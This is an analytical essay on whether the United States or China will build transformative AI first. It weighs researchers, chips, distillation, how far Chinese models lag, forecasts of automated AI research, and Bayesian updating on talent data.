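Comparing companies with universities is a better way to separate the effect of researchers from that of computing power and money, because both hire from the same labour market. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 percent. Universities alone produced one, and companies and universities together produced five. In Akcigit and colleagues' payroll records, about a third of American AI researchers worked outside industry in 2019. Those researchers evidently could not build leading models without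 the computing power and money that companies have. Universities also reward papers more than products, which explains some of the difference, but incentives alone are unlikely to explain a ratio of 87 to 1.

The pattern is milder between countries. China had about 1.2 NeurIPS authors for every one in the United States, and 0.6 notable models for every American one. In the example of countries A and B, a ratio of 0.6 would fit an elasticity between 2 and 3, close to Whitfill and Wu's first estimate. This match means little because the example's inputs are invented, Chinese companies use rented compute, and much of what they know comes from abroad.

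### How far Chinese models are behind

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of benchmarks in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). *Import AI 465* (Clark 2026) reports that on hacking tasks alone, the UK AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

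In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website, and Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. The size of the gap depends heavily on the task, so one coding test can't show that it has closed.

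Estimates of China's AI gap with the US look much smaller in percent. Caixin Global, citing the AI Index, gives 2.7 percent. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, put it at about 3 percent in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

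The percentage gap between two models' benchmark scores is a poor measure of how many months one trails the other. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been about 8 points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Leading models score around 150, so the gap is about 5 percent, but it represents four months of progress. It is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which users would probably not consider negligible.

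Even a gap measured in months depends on the method, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose a Chinese model released in June scores 145, and American models scored 144 the previous December and 150 in March. The lag is six months if an analyst compares it with the December model and three months if they use the March one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 recommends fitting smooth curves to both countries' models and comparing the curves. All these estimates also cover only released models, but who develops advanced AI first depends on what laboratories are running internally.

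A lag of four to nine months is surprisingly short, given the difference in chips. Colossus 2 has 14 times the capacity of Horinger, and Nvidia's output is 25 times Huawei's. If world capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, it takes about 2.2 years to grow 14-fold and 2.7 years to grow 25-fold, so a country whose capability depended only on domestically made chips would be more than two years behind. Rented and smuggled Nvidia chips explain part of the difference, as do good researchers who use compute efficiently. The rest probably comes from knowledge that other people produced.

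### How knowledge crosses borders without people

Papers are the oldest channel through which ideas spread between laboratories. Every leading laboratory in both countries has built on Google's transformer paper. Ideas also travel the other way, as residual networks did from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. A published result can help even without the details, as OpenAI's o1 probably helped DeepSeek. But developers now share less. Stanford HAI reports that they withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only 4.

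Open models transfer more than papers do, because the weights contain the results of training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model and train it further, so a capability can be available far from where it was developed. If the best open models are four months behind the closed ones, a company in Nairobi or Warsaw can use a model as good as the world's best from four months ago without employing any researchers who could have built it.

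Developers can learn from closed models too, through distillation. They send many questions to a stronger model, collect its answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. They pay mainly for the questions, because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the research and training. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways to do this with American models (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

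Distillation might explain why Kimi K3 is excellent at front-end coding but mediocre at hacking. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. The public versions of leading American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a company that trained on their answers would collect plenty of good website code but few working exploits. But the results would look the same if Moonshot had focused on coding, for which it has many customers.

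A company can learn which expensive experiments failed elsewhere by hiring just one person, such as the chief AI scientist Tencent hired after his time at OpenAI.

These channels weaken the link between where researchers live and where capability appears, and they help followers more than leaders. A country that only copied, and always took six months to do it, would stay six months behind whether it had a thousand researchers or ten thousand, as long as it had enough to do the copying. Its models would look impressive for the size of its research effort, but it could never be first. A short lag is therefore poor evidence that a country would lead if it had no one to follow. China has done more than copy, since Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a world ranking for coding agents in June 2026, and Moonshot followed in front-end coding. But these leads are in particular skills, and every model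 at the top of Epoch AI's overall index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

Developments in November 2026 may show how much Chinese laboratories depended on outside help. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the US government and American AI companies clamping down on distillation and foreign chips at the same time. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, says the clampdown also covers smuggled chips and that the American lead has already grown from between three and six months to nine, but does not make clear where those figures come from. Chinese laboratories will have roughly the same researchers in 2027 as in 2026. If they fall much further behind, they must have kept close largely through foreign compute and knowledge. Because the clampdown affects both, it will not be possible to tell how much each contributed.

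## How training time and automated research affect forecasts of who will be first

Governments can cut off a rival's supply of chips within months, but they need most of a decade to train more researchers. A student who started an American doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in about 2033, or in 2031 or 2032 if they are quick. A current first-year undergraduate who goes on to a doctorate will finish it in about 2037. Some forecasters now expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers before the doctoral students who started in 2026 finish their second year.

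### Forecasts that change faster than a student can train

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group of the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published such a forecast on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which would be close to transformative AI, will arrive before 2028.

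Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). On an index that combines many tests into one score, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year. Since October 2025 they have gained about 29 a year, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95 percent range for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

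METR guessed that AI now causes about 80 percent of the extra speed. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which fits the forecasters' estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers.

Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

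| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in productivity from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
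| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on figures from Anthropic, and an error in those figures would shift their results together. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Either AI's effect on progress grew abruptly after August, or METR's estimate is too high.

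The group's dates have also moved a great deal. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its software engineers. By November, Kokotajlo expected the superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, before mid-2028. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to 75 percent.

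A forecast date can move by more than a year within a few months, so asking which talent figures would matter under several dates is safer than using one date to decide which figures to ignore.

### Which people matter for 2028, 2035 and 2045

The table assumes that researchers need three years of experience after a seven-year doctorate before they contribute much. The third column also assumes that a country's AI workforce grows by 10 percent a year, an invented figure, while 2.3 percent of its members leave each year, the rate in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample of Chinese researchers in the United States.

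| Transformative AI arrives at the end of | Latest useful start of a doctorate | Share of that year's workforce already at work in 2026 | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2018 | 79% | Present staff of frontier laboratories |
| 2035 | 2025 | 34% | Recent graduates and current doctoral students |
| 2045 | 2035 | 11% | Today's applicants, undergraduates and schoolchildren |

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, most of the people who could build it are already working. The most relevant evidence is therefore who works for the few leading laboratories, who is moving between them, and whether their foreign staff can keep their visas. More doctoral places at Stanford or Tsinghua would come too late to make much difference, though students write papers and take internships long before they graduate, and some drop out to join companies.

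First destinations and five-year stay rates are much more useful for forecasting 2035 than for forecasting earlier years, because the graduates of the late 2020s will be running projects by then. China's many students, who make up nearly half of its AI researchers according to City AM, also start to matter in forecasts that far ahead.

In a forecast for 2045, the youngest relevant researchers are about 13 years old now. Today's undergraduates could have eight or more years of experience after a doctorate by then, so changes in university places, applications and immigration policy would have time to affect the supply of researchers. But forecasting that far ahead from talent data is mostly guesswork. The year 2045 is as far away as 2007, when neither DeepMind nor OpenAI existed. The share of NeurIPS authors working in China rose from 11 to 41 percent in six years.

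### How much AI research AI already does

All these dates assume people will still be doing the research. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little help, ran on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

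The 26 percent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the company used its own models to rate the work. It doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers, because people still supervise the work Claude leads and the figure measures a share of the work rather than of its value.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures how often agents finish a task with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

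| Research task | Success without help | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 46%, up from 23% in March | October 2026 |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 35%, up from 13% in March | October 2026 |
| Watching training runs for problems | 79% | August to mid-October 2026 |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | 25% | August to mid-October 2026 |

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone. Researchers who trust agents more will give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also have learned which tasks agents usually fail and stopped delegating those, which would exaggerate the improvement.

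Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering. OpenAI's best and worst results, 79 and 25 percent, are both in engineering under that definition. A laboratory may therefore need human specialists in some kinds of engineering after AI has taken over parts of the research, which complicates the common idea that AI will take over the engineering and leave the research to people.

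One of those parts may be designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight new problems typical of frontier AI research. The model being tested designed each experiment and drew conclusions from the result, while the same coding agent always wrote and ran the code, so a model could not score higher by programming better. Sherburn measured how much computing power a model needed to match the best expert attempt on each problem. A model that needed half as much as the expert used would score 2.

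Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The 95 percent range is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the best experts, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models on this test has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Matching what experts can do has therefore become much cheaper, but the quality of the models' final results has improved no faster than before.

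Sherburn also gave the models their problems, and choosing the problem is often the most important decision in research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something closer to that choice by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better and comparing the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. They estimate that human researchers would agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. With only 92 pairs, chance could move Fable 5's score by about 10 points either way, so its result was barely distinguishable from guessing. But safety proposals are unusually hard to judge, and AI may do better where a benchmark quickly shows whether an idea worked.

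Models are getting better at smaller research decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. The test may overstate Claude's ability, since people are most likely to choose badly at difficult points.

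### Whether compute replaces people or makes a few of them matter more

Automated research could make human talent almost irrelevant if a laboratory's progress is limited by chips, but it could make people who can direct AI agents more valuable if there are too few of them.

Suppose country A has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 10,000 agents, while country B has 1,200 researchers and enough chips to run 1,000 agents. If an agent works as well as a person and needs no supervision, A has the equivalent of 11,000 researchers and B has 2,200. A then has five times B's research workforce, even though B has 20 percent more people.

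Now suppose that every agent needs supervision and one person can direct only five. A can use just 5,000 of its 10,000 agents, and each researcher it hires lets it use five more. B's researchers could direct 6,000 agents but have only 1,000, so hiring another researcher adds nothing. Researchers are then worth most in the country with plenty of chips, so A has a strong reason to hire B's researchers, and they have a reason to move.

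The cost of agents shows how much compute a researcher can now use. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agents a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to EconoTimes. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 and $5.75 million. Giving 10,000 researchers the median amount would cost $6 billion a year, although a laboratory that runs its own models presumably pays less than the list price. A country with many researchers and few chips could not give most of them this much compute. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that the value of agent use there had recently been doubling about once a month.

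The same figures give some support to the idea that a few people will matter more. Between September and October, use rose by 62 percent for the median researcher and by 105 percent at the 90th percentile, so use at the 90th percentile went from about 7.6 to 9.6 times the median. If these heavy users are getting useful work from the extra agents, output is becoming more concentrated among them. But the increase may only reflect a switch to more expensive models.

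OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount. If those answers are right, losing 1 percent of compute hurts a team more than losing 1 percent of its staff. But the question was hypothetical, and researchers may choose differently if they have to make the cuts.

Anthropic expects people to keep directing AI research for now. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that the company considers possible: progress stalls, AI keeps making research more efficient while people decide its direction, or AI takes over its own development entirely. In the second, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic places itself on this second path, and human review of code has already become its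 bottleneck.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why a bottleneck like this can make people more valuable. If AI does 90 percent of a project instantly and people do the other 10 percent at their old speed, the project finishes ten times faster. After that, better AI for the automated part makes no difference, so further gains have to come from the people or from automating their work.

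AI progress speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments still take time and chips. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that everyone in a laboratory would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. Redwood Research understands the AI Futures Project's model to require a speedup of about eight times, and a statement by Anthropic implies about forty.

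If progress rises with a fixed power of researchers' speed, these three figures imply that doubling everyone's speed would raise the pace of progress by 35, 26 and 14 percent. Doubling the number of researchers would probably help less, because each experiment often depends on the last, and twelve people can't finish such a sequence twice as fast as six.

Current evidence fits the idea that people still matter for directing the work. Claude does none of the measured work at Anthropic entirely alone, and models are poor at judging proposals. People might remain useful even after a superhuman AI researcher exists. Lifland and colleagues define one by comparing AI without people to people without AI, and a company might do better still with both, though no one knows how long that would last.

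In either case, the yearly number of AI doctorates becomes a weaker predictor of who will be first. If agents replace researchers, the number of chips matters more. If 100 people can direct the work of 10,000, it matters who those 100 are and whether they work somewhere with enough compute. A larger pool of graduates is more likely to include exceptional people, but DeepSeek and OpenAI each credited only about 20 people with a central role in their early reasoning models.

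Automation could also widen an existing lead. Suppose AI speeds up progress at the leading laboratory by a factor of 1.7, while a rival seven months behind continues at the old speed. Measured in months of progress at the old speed, the gap would grow by 0.7 months every month and pass 15 months within a year. In practice the rival would get much of the same help, because the best open models are only about four months behind the closed ones. It would still need enough chips to run many copies of an open model.

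### Forecasts that name a winner

Forecasters have given far more attention to when advanced AI will arrive than to who will build it. Surveys of AI researchers and questions on forecasting platforms are mostly about timing. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. Those predictions don't settle which of the three, if any, will develop it first.

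*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that names a fictional winner, OpenBrain, and puts other companies three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain is racing against American competitors and against China, whose leading company is "DeepCent". The scenario thus uses a company's nationality to determine where advanced AI is developed. Its "superhuman AI" has a greater impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution did, so it more than meets the definition of transformative AI. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

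Kokotajlo and colleagues described one of many possible futures, and they had to choose a leader even if they considered the race close. Their choice of the United States therefore doesn't show how likely they thought it was to be first. Someone who put the chance of an American win at 55 percent could have written the same scenario as someone who put it at 95 percent.

In their November 2026 summary, Lifland and colleagues seem to expect an American developer to be first, though they do not explicitly predict who will be. Their main evidence comes from Anthropic. They also warn that if "we" train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. If they are right about theft, being first might give only a short lead, and a Chinese laboratory could then run a leading system that its own researchers had not developed.

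Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down much, although they urge the whole industry to pause. A pause could change who is first as well as when. If only American laboratories paused for a year, a Chinese laboratory seven months behind could overtake them, provided it could keep up its pace without a leader to learn from.

A forecasting platform could ask directly which country will be first, but the question would need a rule for assigning a company like Google DeepMind to a country. It would also need a rule for systems kept secret. A company could use a superhuman AI researcher internally for months, so the first to announce one might not be the first to have built it.

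### What talent data should do to a forecast

A forecaster who already has a view about who will be first can use Bayes' rule to update it when new evidence arrives. For two countries, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the US is first ÷ chance of the evidence if China is first)

Suppose a forecaster thinks the United States is four times as likely as China to be first, and ignores other countries. Then a study shows that more top researchers work in China than in the United States, as the Carnegie Endowment found for NeurIPS authors. The forecaster thinks this result is twice as likely if China will be first as it is if the United States will be. The odds in favor of the United States then fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which lowers its chance of being first from 80 to 67 percent.

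Of 100 imaginary futures, the United States is first in 80 and China in 20. The result appears in 24 of the American futures (30 percent) and 12 of the Chinese ones (60 percent). The United States is therefore first in 24 of the 36 futures where the result appears, or two-thirds.

The arithmetic is sound, but the judgement that the evidence is "twice as likely" is hard to defend. Nobody has built transformative AI, so there are no past cases to show how often the country with more conference authors gets there first. The number has to come from a theory of how much researchers matter compared with chips and money, and people disagree widely about that.

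Suppose that if talent determines who is first, the study's result has a 60 percent chance of appearing if China is first and a 20 percent chance if the United States is. If chips determine it, the result has a 40 percent chance whichever country is first. If talent and chips are equally likely to be decisive, the result is 1.7 times as likely when China is first (50 percent against 30), and the odds on the United States fall from 4:1 to 2.4:1. If the chance that talent is decisive is only one in five, the ratio is 1.2 and the odds fall only to 3.3:1. On these figures, a forecaster who uses the factor of two is assuming that talent is more likely than chips to be decisive.

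The forecast also depends on the measure used. China is ahead in NeurIPS authors, but American institutions had the larger share of the papers that ICLR chose for talks, so a forecaster who used only the talks could end up above 4 to 1. The starting odds may also reflect some of this evidence already. Someone who settled on 4 to 1 in 2026 probably knew that China trains many AI researchers, and lowering the odds for that reason would count the same fact twice.

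Forecasters can make a bigger mistake by treating several talent measures as independent. China has the most NeurIPS authors, ICLR poster authors and AI publications. If each finding were twice as likely in worlds where China comes first, and the findings were independent, together they would multiply the odds for China by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The odds would go from 4 to 1 for the United States to 2 to 1 for China.

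But the three findings largely describe the same people. A researcher in Beijing who publishes at NeurIPS probably submits to ICLR too, and both papers end up in the publication databases. A forecaster who already knows the NeurIPS result should therefore expect a similar ICLR result whichever country will be first. The chance of that result might be 90 percent if China will be first and 85 percent if the United States will, which would lower the odds favoring the United States only from 2:1 to 1.9:1. If the forecaster instead doubled the odds for China with each finding, the forecast would end up favoring China.

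Even a perfect measure of talent would not show who will be first, because the country with the most researchers may start too far behind to catch up in time. Suppose Chinese laboratories are seven months behind today and, thanks to a larger workforce, close the gap by a fifth of a month every month. They would catch up after 35 months, in late 2029. They would still be behind if transformative AI arrived in 2028, but would have been ahead for more than five years if it arrived in 2035. Talent data should therefore hardly affect a forecast for 2028 but could reasonably change one for 2035.
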